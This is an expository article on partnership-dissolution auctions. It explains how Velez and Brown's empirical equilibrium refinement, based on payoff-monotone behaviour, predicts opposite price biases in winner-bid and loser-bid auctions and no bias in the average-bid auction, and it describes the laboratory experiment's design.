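# Do auction bids track expected payoffs? Laboratory tests and the biases that equilibrium refinements predict

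## The auctions, their Nash equilibria and the meaning of payoff-tracking bids

A Nash equilibrium of a game is a profile of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. Many auctions have more than one equilibrium, and these can have quite different prices, so knowing the rules may not tell us who will do well. Game theorists have tried to narrow the set with refinements, which are rules that keep some Nash equilibria as plausible and discard the rest. Most of the older refinements start from what a careful reasoner would do. In *Empirical Equilibrium* (2018), Rodrigo Velez and Alexander Brown, economists at Texas A&M University, started instead from a regularity that experimenters can look for in data: a player chooses one action more often than another only if it has the higher expected payoff, given what everyone else is doing. They worked out what this regularity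 implies for auctions in which two co-owners settle who keeps an item, and then ran those auctions in a laboratory.

Such auctions are meant for a divorcing couple with one house, heirs with one farm, or business partners who want to part. Splitting the item would destroy much of its value, and selling it to a stranger may be costly, so one owner has to buy the other out. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, proposed a simple family of auctions in which the highest bidder takes the item and pays each of the other partners a share of a weighted average of the two highest bids. They assumed that each partner knows only their own value, and proved that partners with equal shares can always use such an auction to get the item to whoever values it most, with everyone expecting to do at least as well as by keeping their share. This is harder with unequal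 shares; with two partners and values spread evenly over an interval, it works only if neither owns more than 57.7%.

McAfee's *Amicable divorce* (1992) studies two-partner auctions in which the price is either the winner's bid or the loser's bid. It also covers the "Texas shootout" common in American partnership contracts, where one owner names a price and the other must either buy or sell at it. Van Essen and Wooders (2016), in *Dissolving a Partnership Dynamically*, describe McAfee's paper as the only earlier study of the problem with risk-averse partners. In *Symmetric Divide-and-Choose*, Van Essen and Wooders (2024) recount McAfee's findings that the shootout can leave the item with the owner who values it less and that naming the price is a disadvantage. An auction priced halfway between the two bids is in commercial use. Brown and Velez (2020), in *Empirical bias and efficiency of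 alpha-auctions*, quote a web service, Fair Outcomes Inc., describing its "fair buy-sell" procedure.

Velez and Brown changed one assumption by letting the two owners know each other's values, so that only the arbitrator who runs the auction does not know them. This seems realistic for a long marriage or an old partnership, and it makes the equilibria easy to write down.

### The payment rule

Both owners submit a sealed bid, a whole number between zero and some cap. The higher bidder takes the item and pays the other owner

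price = *a* × (higher bid) + (1 − *a*) × (lower bid).

The weight *a* is 1 in the winner-bid auction, 1/2 in the average-bid auction and 0 in the loser-bid auction. With bids of 118 and 104, the prices are 118, 111 and 104 respectively. If the bids are equal, the item goes to the co-owner who values it more. That was the tie rule in the experiment; some of the theory uses a coin toss, which changes little. Older papers describe the same auctions in other units. Cramton and colleagues put their weight *k* on the lower bid, so *k* = 1 − *a*, and they divide the payment by the number of partners, so a winning bid of 220 in their units equals 110 in the units used here.

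In a partnership auction, a bidder who values the item at *v* receives *v* − price after winning and the price itself after losing. When an outside seller runs an ordinary first-price or second-price auction, the loser receives nothing, whatever the winner paid. This leads to the well-known advice that bidders in a second-price auction should bid exactly what the item is worth to them, since their own bid affects only whether they win and not what they pay.

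The advice fails once the loser has a stake in the price. An exercise in *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) has two bidders with values of 10 and 6 in a second-price auction where the loser receives half of what the winner pays. If both bid their values, the second bidder loses and collects 3. With a bid of 8, the second bidder would still lose but would collect 4. Every co-owner in a partnership auction is in this position and has to consider the price both as a possible buyer and as a possible seller.

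### Expected payoffs, mixed strategies and equilibrium

From here on, the lower-value bidder values the item at 200 and the higher-value bidder at 240. These are the net values in one of the experiment's settings, where the loser received a second item worth the same to both bidders.

The expected payoff of a bid is the average payoff it would earn against the other bidder's actual distribution of bids. Suppose that in the winner-bid auction the higher-value bidder bids 104 half the time and 112 half the time. If the lower-value bidder bids 100, they always lose and receive 104 or 112, an average of 108. If they bid 106, half the time they win, pay 106 for an item worth 200 and keep 94, and half the time they lose and receive 112, an average of 103. For a risk-neutral bidder, these averages are also the expected utilities. An observer who knows the distribution can calculate this average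 for every possible bid, including bids that nobody made, which makes the approach testable.

A distribution over bids, such as "104 half the time and 112 half the time", is a mixed strategy. A single bid made with certainty is a pure strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, each bidder gives positive probability only to bids with the highest expected payoff against the other bidder's strategy. The equilibrium is strict if each bidder's bid is the only best reply, so that switching to any other bid would lower that bidder's expected payoff.

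### The Nash range and the equity surplus

In all three auctions, each bidder can guarantee a payoff of at least half their own value by bidding half of it. The lower-value bidder, whose value is 200, can bid 100. The price always lies between the two bids, so if this bidder wins, they pay at most 100 and keep at least 100. If they lose, they receive the price, which is at least 100. The same reasoning guarantees the higher-value bidder at least 120.

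In equilibrium, each bidder gets at least the payoff they can guarantee themselves. If the higher-value bidder takes the item at price *p*, then 240 − *p* must be at least 120 and *p* must be at least 100, so *p* lies between 100 and 120. The item cannot go for certain to the lower-value bidder, who would pay no more than 100, while the other would accept no less than 120. The bids from half the lower value to half the higher value form the Nash range. Its length, here 20, is the equity surplus, the amount left to divide after each bidder receives their guarantee (240 − 100 − 120 = 20). At a price of 104, the lower-value bidder gets 4 of the 20 and the higher-value bidder gets 16, while at 110 they split it evenly.

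Prices in this range can also be called fair, in the sense that neither bidder would swap places with the other. The higher-value bidder prefers the item at price *p* to a payment of *p* as long as *p* is at most 120, and the lower-value bidder prefers the payment as long as *p* is at least 100. This kind of fairness does not determine how the two divide the 20 between those limits. The seller wants a price of 120, while the buyer wants 100.

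When bidders randomize, guarantees alone are not quite enough, because the item might sometimes go to the wrong owner. Velez and Brown (2020) resolve this case in *Empirical bias of extreme-price auctions*. Their argument for the winner-bid auction, which assumes that ties go to the higher-value bidder, is roughly as follows.

Suppose the higher-value bidder's highest bid were above 120. The lower-value bidder would never bid more than that, because it would mean buying at a bad price when losing pays well. The higher-value bidder could then gain by lowering that bid by one unit, because a win would cost less and a loss would still pay more than 120. This rules out bids above 120, and a longer argument of the same type rules out bids below 100. The lower-value bidder also never bids above the higher-value bidder's lowest bid, because winning would cost more than 100 while losing would pay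 at least 100. The higher-value bidder can therefore always win with that lowest bid and has no reason to bid more, so the price is always the same amount, somewhere from 100 to 120.

The lower-value bidder can still randomize, sometimes bidding below 110. Suppose the higher-value bidder always bids 110, while the lower-value bidder bids 110 with probability 3/5 and 90 with probability 2/5. The higher-value bidder earns 130. Bidding 90 instead would earn 150 with probability 2/5 and 110 with probability 3/5, an average of 126, and any other bid would also earn less than 130. The lower-value bidder earns 110 from any bid up to 110 and less than 90 from any higher bid. Neither can improve, so this is a Nash equilibrium, with the same payoffs as if both always bid 110.

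In the loser-bid auction, the roles are reversed. The lower-value bidder bids one amount in the range with certainty, the higher-value bidder bids at or above it, and again every whole-number price from 100 to 120 is the outcome of some equilibrium. The two auctions therefore have essentially the same set of Nash equilibrium payoffs. Velez and Brown say "essentially" because breaking ties with a coin toss allows a few extra equilibria, with both bidders bidding 100 in the winner-bid auction or both bidding 120 in the loser-bid auction, in which the item occasionally goes to the lower-value bidder. These equilibria lower the combined expected payoff by at most one bid unit, which is one cent if bids are in cents.

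An arbitrator who trusted Nash equilibrium and nothing else would have no ground for preferring one of these two auctions to the other.

### Why the average-bid auction is different

Suppose both bidders bid 110. The higher-value bidder then gets the item and earns 130, and the lower-value bidder receives 110. The table shows what a bidder would earn by changing their bid by four units while the other still bids 110.

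| Change from both bidding 110 | Winner-bid | Average-bid | Loser-bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-value bidder (now earning 110) bids 106 | 110 | 108 | 106 |
| Lower-value bidder (now earning 110) bids 114 | 86 | 88 | 90 |
| Higher-value bidder (now earning 130) bids 106 | 110 | 108 | 106 |
| Higher-value bidder (now earning 130) bids 114 | 126 | 128 | 130 |

No change raises a bidder's payoff in any column, so it is an equilibrium in all three auctions for both bidders to bid 110. In the winner-bid column, the lower-value bidder loses nothing by dropping to 106, since only the winner's bid affects the price. In the loser-bid column, the higher-value bidder loses nothing by rising to 114. The average-bid auction is the only one in which every change lowers the bidder's payoff, because both bids affect the price.

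This holds at every price in the range. Suppose both bid *p*. If the lower-value bidder lowers their bid by *x*, they receive *x*/2 less. If they raise it by *x*, they buy at *p* + *x*/2 and keep 200 − *p* − *x*/2, which is less than *p* whenever *p* is at least 100. If the higher-value bidder raises their bid by *x*, they pay *x*/2 more. If they lower it by *x*, they sell for *p* − *x*/2, which is less than 240 − *p* whenever *p* is at most 120. So each whole number from 100 to 120 is the price in a strict equilibrium of the average-bid auction, as Brown and Velez note. They claim only that the average-bid auction has all the equilibrium payoffs of the other two auctions, and it may have more.

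This result depends on the tie rule. If a coin toss decided ties, the higher-value bidder would rather bid 111 and be sure of the item, and in strict equilibria the two bids would be one unit apart instead of equal.

### Weakly dominated bids

The free moves in the table matter for weak dominance, one of the oldest ideas in the refinement literature. A bid is weakly dominated if another bid never does worse and sometimes does better. In the winner-bid auction, 100 weakly dominates every higher bid for the lower-value bidder. For example, if the other owner bids 110 or more, bids of 100 and 110 both lose and bring in the same payment. If the other owner bids less, a bid of 110 wins and leaves the bidder 90, while a bid of 100 secures at least 100. In the loser-bid auction, the reverse argument shows that 120 weakly dominates every lower bid for the higher-value bidder.

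Many refinements discard any equilibrium in which a bidder uses a weakly dominated bid. In the winner-bid auction, this leaves only a price of 100, because if the lower-value bidder never bids above 100, the higher-value bidder need not either. In the loser-bid auction, it leaves only a price of 120. The same 21 prices were possible in both auctions before the refinement, and the two that remain are at opposite ends of that range, where one owner gets the whole equity surplus. The average-bid auction keeps all its equilibria, since a bid that is the only best reply to some bid of the other owner cannot be weakly dominated.

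The rule is drastic for a fairly mild fault. A lower-value bidder who bids 110 in the winner-bid auction takes a risk only if the other owner bids below 110, and the threat of such a high bid keeps the price above 100.

### Weak payoff monotonicity

Velez and Brown's property does not forbid any particular bid. It restricts how often a bidder makes one bid compared with another. Write σᵢ(*b*) for the probability that bidder *i* bids *b*, and Uᵢ(*b*) for the expected payoff of that bid given the other bidder's strategy. A profile of strategies is weakly payoff-monotone if, for each bidder *i* and each pair of bids *b* and *d*,

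σᵢ(*b*) > σᵢ(*d*) implies Uᵢ(*b*) > Uᵢ(*d*).

When a bidder plays one bid more often than another, the more frequent bid has the higher expected payoff, regardless of which bid is larger.

In an invented example, the winner-bid auction has the same values but allows only three bids, 100, 110 and 120. The higher-value bidder plays them with probabilities 50%, 30% and 20%. If the lower-value bidder bids 100, they always lose and receive the other's bid, for an expected payoff of 107. Bidding 110 gives them 90 with probability 50%, 110 with probability 30% and 120 with probability 20%, for an expected payoff of 102. Bidding 120 gives them 80 against either of the two lower bids and 120 against the highest, for an expected payoff of 88.

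| Lower-value bidder's bid | Expected payoff | Distribution that satisfies the property | Distribution that violates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 107 | 70% | 70% |
| 110 | 102 | 20% | 10% |
| 120 | 88 | 10% | 20% |

The probabilities in the first distribution fall as payoffs fall, so it satisfies the property. The second distribution violates it only because the bidder plays 120 twice as often as 110, although 120 earns 14 less. The property must also hold for the higher-value bidder, whose expected payoffs against the first distribution are 132, 129 and 120 from bids of 100, 110 and 120. These payoffs are in the same order as the bids' probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, so the whole profile is weakly payoff-monotone.

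It is also far from Nash equilibrium, because the lower-value bidder would do best to bid 100 every time but chooses a worse bid three times out of ten. The property allows mistakes of any frequency, provided that no bid is more common than another that pays at least as well. Someone who chose among the three bids with equal probability would also satisfy it, because it does not restrict the payoffs of equally common bids. Full payoff monotonicity, a stricter version, requires the ranking of bids by frequency to match their ranking by payoff exactly, with equal frequencies for equal payoffs.

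In another way the condition is demanding, because one reversed pair breaks it and hundreds of possible bids form tens of thousands of pairs. The failing distribution in the table still puts 70% on the best bid, and most people would say that such a bidder responds to payoffs. The looser notion of payoff tracking requires only that bidders tend to choose bids with higher expected payoffs more often, so it allows exceptions like this one. An experimenter can also measure how strong the tendency is.

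A Nash equilibrium need not satisfy weak payoff monotonicity. In the average-bid auction, both owners bidding 110 satisfies it, because each owner's bid earns strictly more than any other bid would. In the winner-bid auction, the same pair of bids violates it. The lower-value bidder always bids 110 and never 106, although both bids earn 110, so a difference in payoff cannot explain the difference in frequency.

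Empirical equilibrium, the refinement that Velez and Brown built on weak payoff monotonicity, keeps any Nash equilibrium that weakly payoff-monotone behavior can approximate arbitrarily closely, even if the equilibrium itself lacks the property. The 2026 version of *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium* (2019) uses a newer name, approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium (APME). One source of such behavior is quantal response equilibrium (QRE), a model in which players make errors, errors that lose more payoff are rarer, and everyone responds to the others' noisy play. Its standard forms satisfy weak payoff monotonicity. In the average-bid auction, every price from 100 to 120 survives because a strict equilibrium supports it, and strict equilibria are weakly payoff-monotone. In the winner-bid and loser-bid auctions, a price survives only if weakly payoff-monotone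 bids can come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium that supports it.

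## How payoff-tracking behavior leads to opposite biases in two auctions

The opening example in *Empirical Equilibrium*, a small game by the game theorist Roger Myerson, shows what empirical equilibrium rules out. Two players each choose A or B. Both receive 1 if both choose A, and otherwise neither receives anything. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by switching alone. But A never yields a lower payoff than B, so a player who chose B more often than A would violate weak payoff monotonicity. Players who satisfy this property choose A at least half the time, so their behavior cannot approach the equilibrium in which both always choose B.

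### From a regularity to a refinement

A Nash equilibrium is an empirical equilibrium if some sequence of weakly payoff-monotone profiles converges to it. These profiles need not be equilibria themselves.

Velez and Brown justify the definition with a thought experiment. A researcher samples behavior in many games and builds a theory that implies weak payoff monotonicity. If the theory is right, every distribution of play the researcher observes will be weakly payoff-monotone. If play then converges to a Nash equilibrium as players gain experience, that equilibrium must belong to the closure of the set of weakly payoff-monotone profiles, which is the set plus all its limits. An equilibrium outside the closure is at least some fixed distance from every profile the theory allows, so play will never converge to it. The researcher can conclude this without knowing anything else about how people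 learn or why they err.

The argument does not show that play will approach an equilibrium. Even uniformly random play satisfies weak payoff monotonicity, so the property predicts little on its own. It becomes restrictive when behavior is also close to equilibrium, and data can contradict either the monotonicity or the closeness. Velez and Brown point out that if the property holds, an equilibrium that fails the refinement is implausible, but an equilibrium may pass and never matter in practice.

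The 2026 version of *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium*, which uses the refinement's newer name, APME, starts from full rather than weak payoff monotonicity. Fewer profiles are fully monotone, but a small adjustment makes any weakly monotone profile fully monotone, so the two sets of profiles have the same limits. The old and new definitions therefore select the same equilibria. The new definition also covers games in which players have private information.

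In most games the refinement discards nothing. A 1973 theorem by John Harsanyi, discussed in *Empirical Equilibrium*, implies that if a game's payoffs are drawn at random, all its Nash equilibria are empirical equilibria with probability one. But auction payoffs follow from rules that often make a bidder indifferent among many bids, as when a losing bid in the winner-bid auction has no effect on the price. The refinement may discard equilibria that rest on such indifference.

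### Quantal response equilibrium

The best-known models with the monotonicity property are the quantal response equilibria that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. In the logit version, bidder *i* makes bid *b* with probability

σᵢ(*b*) = exp(λUᵢ(*b*)) / Σ exp(λUᵢ(*d*)),

where the sum runs over all allowed bids *d*, and λ measures how sensitive the bidder is to payoffs. At λ = 0, all bids are equally likely. As λ grows, the probability concentrates on the best bids. For a bidder whose three possible bids earn 107, 102 and 88, a λ of 0.1 gives probabilities of about 57%, 35% and 9%. With a λ of 0.5, the best bid has a probability of 92% and the worst has less than 0.01%.

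This calculation holds the other bidder's play fixed. In equilibrium, the two bidders' distributions must be logit responses to each other.

The logit formula is only one possibility. In a regular QRE, the response can be any function of the payoffs that meets four conditions:

- every action has a positive probability;
- the probabilities change continuously with the payoffs;
- raising the payoff of one action, with the others unchanged, makes that action more likely;
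- an action with a higher payoff is more likely than one with a lower payoff.

Every regular QRE is therefore payoff-monotone. *Empirical Equilibrium* also proves the converse, that if a payoff-monotone profile gives every action a positive probability, some regular response function generates it. Its main theorem is that a profile is an empirical equilibrium exactly when it is the limit of regular QREs whose response functions approach utility maximization. So an experimenter who expects a regular QRE to fit the data should also expect play to approach an empirical equilibrium if it approaches any equilibrium. Logit QREs alone can have a smaller set of limits.

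### Can these models fail a test?

The theorem is of little help if QRE can fit any behavior. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that, without further assumptions, some version of McKelvey and Palfrey's QRE model can reproduce any distribution of behavior in any single normal-form game. This holds even under strong restrictions on the unobserved errors.

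The model adds a random error to each action's payoff and has the player choose the action with the highest total. If the distribution of errors can differ across actions, a modeler can make a bad bid common by giving it errors that are often large and positive. A close fit to one game's data is then little evidence that players respond to payoffs.

Regular QRE doesn't have this freedom, because its monotonicity condition requires that a worse action never be played more often than a better one. In the error model, this condition holds if the errors are independent and identically distributed across actions. The remaining restrictions can be tight even in a single game. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2016) calculates numerical bounds for games with three actions per player. In any regular QRE of one of these games, the column player chooses the first action with probability above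 1/3 and at most 9/22, and the row player chooses the first action with probability below 1/3. *S Equilibrium* (2023) reports a game in which most players chose the same action, a larger share than any regular QRE allows.

This answers the objection in theory, but Haile and colleagues also criticized practice, and *Empirical Equilibrium* concedes that experimenters usually report how well a parametric QRE fits and seldom test monotonicity itself. The prediction for the partnership auctions requires only monotonicity, with no fitted λ or assumed error distribution.

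### What holds up a price in the winner-bid auction

A game with three possible bids, also from *Empirical Equilibrium*, illustrates most of the argument. Top Dog values an item at 40 and Underdog values it at 20. Each bids 10, 15 or 20. The higher bidder gets the item and pays the winning bid to the other player, and Top Dog wins ties.

A price of 15 is possible under weak payoff monotonicity. If Top Dog bids 15, he keeps 25. If he drops to 10, he keeps 30 when Underdog also bids 10, but he loses the item and receives only 15 when she bids 15. He therefore stays at 15 only if Underdog bids 15 at least a third of the time. Because 10 weakly dominates 15 for Underdog, weak payoff monotonicity allows her to bid 15 at most half the time, so any frequency between a third and a half supports a price of 15. A price of 20 would require Underdog to bid 20 every time, which weak payoff monotonicity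 rules out because a bid of 10 never does worse.

With hundreds of possible bids, the same two forces set a limit inside the Nash range. This range runs from *L*, half the lower value, to *H*, half the higher value. Ties go to the higher-value bidder, as they did in the experiment. In an equilibrium with price *p*, the higher-value bidder always bids *p*, while the lower-value bidder bids *p* with some probability *q* and bids less otherwise.

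Suppose that the higher-value bidder considers *p* − 1. If the other bid is below *p*, the higher-value bidder still wins and saves 1. If the other bid is *p*, the higher-value bidder loses the item and receives *p* instead of keeping 2*H* − *p*, which is worse by 2(*H* − *p*). Undercutting does not pay as long as (1 − *q*) ≤ *q* × 2(*H* − *p*), or

*q* ≥ 1 / (2(*H* − *p*) + 1).

When the range is 100 to 120 and the price is 106, a buyer who undercuts either saves 1 or loses 28. To deter undercutting, the lower-value bidder has to bid 106 at least 1/29 of the time, or 3.4%. The required frequency rises with the price because the buyer has less to lose at higher prices. It is 4.8% at 110, 33% at 119 and 100% at 120.

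### How often a payoff-tracking bidder can make that bid

A bid of 106 costs the lower-value bidder nothing as long as the other owner never bids less than that. Real bidders sometimes do, and the lower-value bidder then buys at 106 and is left with only 94.

For the lower-value bidder, a bid of 98 is never worse than a bid of 106. If the opponent bids 106 or more, both bids lose and bring in the same payment. If the opponent bids less than 98, both win, and 98 is cheaper. If the opponent bids from 98 to 105, the bidder loses with 98 and receives at least 98, but wins with 106 and keeps 94. Every bid from 94 to 105 is likewise never worse than 106, since losing with any of them brings in at least 94. Weak payoff monotonicity then requires the lower-value bidder to make each of these 12 bids at least as often as 106, so the probability of bidding 106 is at most 1/13.

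For a price *k* units above the bottom of the range, this reasoning applies to the 2*k* + 1 bids from *L* − *k* to *L* + *k*, so the lower-value bidder can bid that price at most 1/(2*k* + 1) of the time. If there are enough bids below the range, this limit and the required frequency already rule out every price above the midpoint. For example, the lower-value bidder would need to bid 111 5.3% of the time but could do so at most 4.3% of the time.

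Bids below 94 lower the cap further, but they are harder to compare with a bid of 106, which does not always earn less than they do. If the opposing bid is 90, a bid of 90 loses and receives 90, which is 4 less than a bid of 106 would earn. If the opposing bid is 98, a bid of 90 receives 98, which is 4 more than a bid of 106 would earn. Which bid has the higher expected payoff therefore depends on how the higher-value bidder deviates.

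Near the equilibrium, the lower-value bidder spreads bids over a long range below 106. If the higher-value bidder raises a bid in that range by 1, they pay 1 more whenever they would have won anyway, but they also beat one more of the opponent's possible bids, which is worth much more. Their expected payoff therefore rises with their bid up to 106, so monotonicity makes a stray bid of 98 at least as common as one of 90. The gain of 4 when the bid is 98 then at least cancels the loss of 4 when it is 90. The same holds for each pair of bids equally far from 94, from 93 and 95 out to 83 and 105.

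The argument could become circular because the higher-value bidder's payoffs depend on how the lower-value bidder spreads their bids. Brown and Velez avoid this by adding one bid at a time. By weak dominance, the bids from 94 up are at least as common as 106, which is enough to make the higher-value bidder's payoff rise from 93 onward. So 93 is also at least as good as 106 and at least as common. Repeating this step adds each lower bid in turn, down to 83.

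The list now contains the 24 bids from 83 to 106, so the cap on 106 is 1/24. In general there are 4*k* such bids and the cap is 1/(4*k*), as long as the bids do not run out at zero. The two conditions for a range from 100 to 120 are:

| Price | Lowest frequency that holds the price | Highest frequency that payoff tracking allows |
|---|---|---|
| 104 | 3.0% | 6.3% |
| 106 | 3.4% | 4.2% |
| 107 | 3.7% | 3.6% |
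| 110 | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| 115 | 9.1% | 1.7% |

A price of 106 passes and 107 fails. Comparing 1/(4*k*) with the required frequency gives 6*k* ≤ 2(*H* − *L*) + 1, so *k* is at most about a third of the equity surplus if there is enough room below the range. The higher-value bidder gets at least 14 of the 20 units.

No laboratory experiment could distinguish a frequency of 3.7% from one of 3.6%, and nobody should expect behavior to change abruptly between 106 and 107. The prediction is more believable for prices much higher in the range, where the two frequencies are far apart.

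The argument also leads to a prediction about bids. The lower-value bidder could support a price of 106 by bidding every number from 83 to 106 equally often, but their average bid would be only 94.5, below the whole Nash range. Brown and Velez prove more generally that if the lower value is at least a third of the higher one, the lower-value bidder's average bid eventually falls below *L* + 1 as payoff-monotone play approaches any equilibrium of the winner-bid auction. If the lower-value bidder gets any of the equity surplus, their average bid is also below the other owner's, and they are the one who randomizes.

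### Why the bound depends on the values and the allowed bids

The cap is tight only if the lower-value bidder has many alternative bids below the price. When the range starts close to zero, the only better bids are the *p* + 1 bids from 0 to *p*. The price must then satisfy *p* + 1 ≤ 2(*H* − *p*) + 1, so it can be at most two thirds of *H*. Of the experiment's four Nash ranges, two start at 10 and two at 100.

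| Nash range | Highest price within the bound | Needed and allowed at that price | Needed and allowed one unit higher | Least the higher-value bidder gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 30 | 20 | 1/21 and 1/21 | 1/19 and 1/22 | 10 of 20 |
| 10 to 110 | 73 | 1/75 and 1/74 | 1/73 and 1/75 | 37 of 100 |
| 100 to 120 | 106 | 1/29 and 1/24 | 1/27 and 1/28 | 14 of 20 |
| 100 to 200 | 133 | 1/135 and 1/132 | 1/133 and 1/135 | 67 of 100 |

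In the range from 10 to 30, the two frequencies are equal at a price of 20. Strictly speaking, this price is ruled out too, because if the lower-value bidder bids each amount from 0 to 19 at least as often as 20, the other owner never earns more from 20 than from 19 and so cannot settle on 20. The bound is therefore one unit too loose in this range.

The theory makes only a weak prediction for the range from 10 to 110, because the refinement excludes only about the top third of it. A price of 73 is still possible and would give the lower-value bidder 63 of the 100 units, so the winner-bid auction need not favor the higher-value bidder. With values of 200 and 400, the range is equally long but starts at 100, and the refinement guarantees the higher-value bidder at least two thirds of the units.

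This dependence on remote bids may seem strange, since a bid of 85 is not the price in any of these equilibria. If an arbitrator banned bids under 100 in the auction with a range from 100 to 120, all 21 Nash prices would remain. But the lower-value bidder could then put probability only on bids of 100 or more, and by the same count the highest price the refinement permits would rise from 106 to 113. *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium* acknowledges that adding redundant strategies can change what the refinement selects. A defender can answer that people who err do spread their errors over the bids available to them, though it would take data to show whether those errors reach as far as 83.

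### The mirror image in the loser-bid auction

In the loser-bid auction, the lower-value bidder always bids the price *p*, and the higher-value bidder bids *p* or more. The lower-value bidder is now tempted to raise their bid to *p* + 1. If the other bid is above *p*, they still lose and receive 1 more. If the other bid is exactly *p*, they win an item they would rather have sold and are worse off by 2(*p* − *L*). To deter this, the higher-value bidder must bid *p* with probability at least 1/(2(*p* − *L*) + 1).

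The higher-value bidder can hold the price down with a low bid of *p*, but risks losing the item if the other owner deviates to a higher bid. Many higher bids are therefore at least as good. If *p* is *k* units below the top of the range, the 4*k* bids from *p* upward must each be at least as common as *p*, so the probability of bidding *p* is again at most 1/(4*k*). In the range from 100 to 120, a price of 114 passes because it requires a probability of 3.4% and the cap is 4.2%, while 113 fails because it requires 3.7% and the cap is 3.6%.

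The numbers are the same because the two auctions are reflections of each other. Replacing each bid with its distance from *P*, the highest allowed bid, turns the loser-bid auction into a winner-bid auction with the roles exchanged and changes payoffs only by a constant. With *P* = 290, the range from 100 to 120 becomes 170 to 190. The highest winner-bid price for that range is 176, which corresponds to a loser-bid price of 290 − 176 = 114.

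Room above the range now matters as room below it did before. If there are too few bids above the range, the cap is 1/(*k* + *P* − *H* + 1), and *k* can be as large as 2(*P* − *L*)/3 − (*P* − *H*). The corresponding theorem in Brown and Velez has −*H* in place of −(*P* − *H*), which appears to be a misprint. For the range from 10 to 30 with a highest bid of 160, the printed formula would let *k* reach 70, although the range is only 20 long. Brown and Velez also describe the loser-bid result as the symmetric counterpart of the other.

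The highest bids that Brown and Velez report for the two short ranges, 160 and 290, leave ample room. The longer ranges need about 100 bids above them for the full effect. With that much room, the two auctions compare as follows:

| Nash range | Winner-bid price at most | Loser-bid price at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 30 | 20 | 24 |
| 10 to 110 | 73 | 77 |
| 100 to 120 | 106 | 114 |
| 100 to 200 | 133 | 167 |

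In all four cases, the two auctions have no possible price in common, although their Nash equilibria have the same prices. For the range from 10 to 110, the gap between the two auctions' possible prices is only four units, so payoff-tracking bidders could in principle produce similar prices in both. For the range from 100 to 200, the gap is a third of the range's length.

### Coin tosses, looser tracking and round numbers

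The bias is stronger if a coin toss decides ties. The higher-value bidder then bids *p* to be certain of beating a bid of *p* − 1. Dropping to *p* − 1 would only tie with that bid, and the higher-value bidder would still get the item half the time. Because dropping is about half as risky as before, the lower-value bidder must bid *p* − 1 about twice as often to deter it, with a probability of at least 1/(*H* − *p* + 1). In the range from 100 to 120, a price of 104 passes because the required probability is 5.9% and up to 7.7% is allowed. A price of 105 fails because 6.3% is required and only 5.9% is allowed.

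Velez and Brown prove that, under this tie rule and with enough room outside the range, the winner-bid prices that survive are essentially the lowest fifth of the range and the loser-bid prices are essentially the highest fifth. They also prove that payoff-monotone behavior can approach an equilibrium at every price within these bounds. Even with almost no room outside the range, this rule guarantees the favored bidder essentially half the equity surplus or more, while the experiment's tie rule does not.

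Both versions assume that bidders are risk-neutral and satisfy weak payoff monotonicity exactly. Velez and Brown relax the second assumption by requiring only that a bid be at least *m* times as common as any bid with an equal or lower expected payoff, where *m* is a number between 0 and 1. With *m* = 0.9, a worse bid can be up to 11% more common than a better one. The surviving prices of the two auctions stay in opposite halves of the range when *m* is close enough to 1, but Velez and Brown do not determine how close it must be.

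A preference for round numbers is a larger departure. People who often bid 105 and never bid 104 violate the condition for every *m* above zero whenever 104 pays at least as well. However, the bias does not depend on bidders using every number. If both owners considered only multiples of five, there would be five possible prices from 100 to 120. To support a price of 105, the lower-value bidder would need to bid it at least 1/7 of the time and could bid it at most 1/4 of the time. To support 110, that bidder would need to bid it at least 1/5 of the time but could bid it at most 1/8 of the time. The highest price would therefore be 105, almost the same as before.

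### Why the average-bid auction has no predicted bias

In the winner-bid auction, the lower-value bidder can support a high price only with bids that are no better than many others, so payoff tracking limits how often the bidder makes those bids. In the average-bid auction, equal bids anywhere in the Nash range form a strict equilibrium, so payoff-tracking bidders can make them every time. Brown and Velez therefore predict no necessary bias here, but they don't predict an even split, since bidders could settle at either end of the range without contradicting the theory.

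The same holds for every auction whose price gives some weight to both bids, however small. Suppose the winner's bid has a weight of 99% and the loser's bid 1%, and both owners bid 115. Dropping to 114 lowers the lower-value bidder's payoff by only a hundredth of a unit, but weak payoff monotonicity depends only on the order of payoffs, so even this difference allows that bidder to bid 115 every time. The predicted bias disappears completely as soon as the weight on the winner's bid falls below 100%. Bidders who respond to the size of a payoff difference, as in a logit QRE with a moderate λ, would hardly notice the change and should bid much as they do in the winner-bid auction. With a weight of one half, each bid affects the price enough for either bidder to notice.

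## Design of the partnership-auction experiment

Economists ran partnership auctions in the laboratory well before Velez and Brown derived these bounds. In *Bid Functions in Auctions and Fair Division Games*, Güth, Ivanova-Stenzel and colleagues (2002) had groups of three co-owners bid for an item and share the price equally. Each owner knew only their own value, which ranged from 50 to 150 in steps of ten. In the equilibrium for risk-neutral bidders, the average price is about 106 under the first-price rule, where the highest bid sets the price, and about 113 under the second-price rule, where the second-highest bid does. The 54 subjects produced the opposite ranking, with average prices of about 124 under the first-price rule and 107 under the second-price rule. Prices were higher under the first-price rule in all six sessions. Payoff tracking implies lower prices under the first-price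 rule for two owners who know each other's values, but after these results it was not obvious that this prediction would hold.

Kittsteiner, Ockenfels and Trhal (2012), in *Partnership dissolution mechanisms in the laboratory*, compared the winner-bid auction with the buy–sell clause, another name for the Texas shootout. Their subjects also had private values. In theory the auction is more efficient, because equilibrium bids rise with the bidder's value and the item always goes to the owner who values it more. Under the clause, the owner who names the price gains by overstating a low value or understating a high one, so the item sometimes goes to the owner who values it less. But many subjects bid their valuations, especially under the clause. In the units used here, that means naming half one's value, the price at which an owner is equally happy to buy or sell. If the other owner then takes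 the better deal, the item goes to whoever values it more. The clause was weakly more efficient than the auction in the experiment.

If owners with known values of 200 and 240 each bid half their value out of habit, they would bid 100 and 120. The price in the winner-bid auction would be 120, which gives the lower-value bidder the whole equity surplus, and the price in the loser-bid auction would be 100, which gives it all to the higher-value bidder. Velez and Brown predict the opposite bias in each auction, so an experiment with known values can distinguish this habit from payoff tracking.

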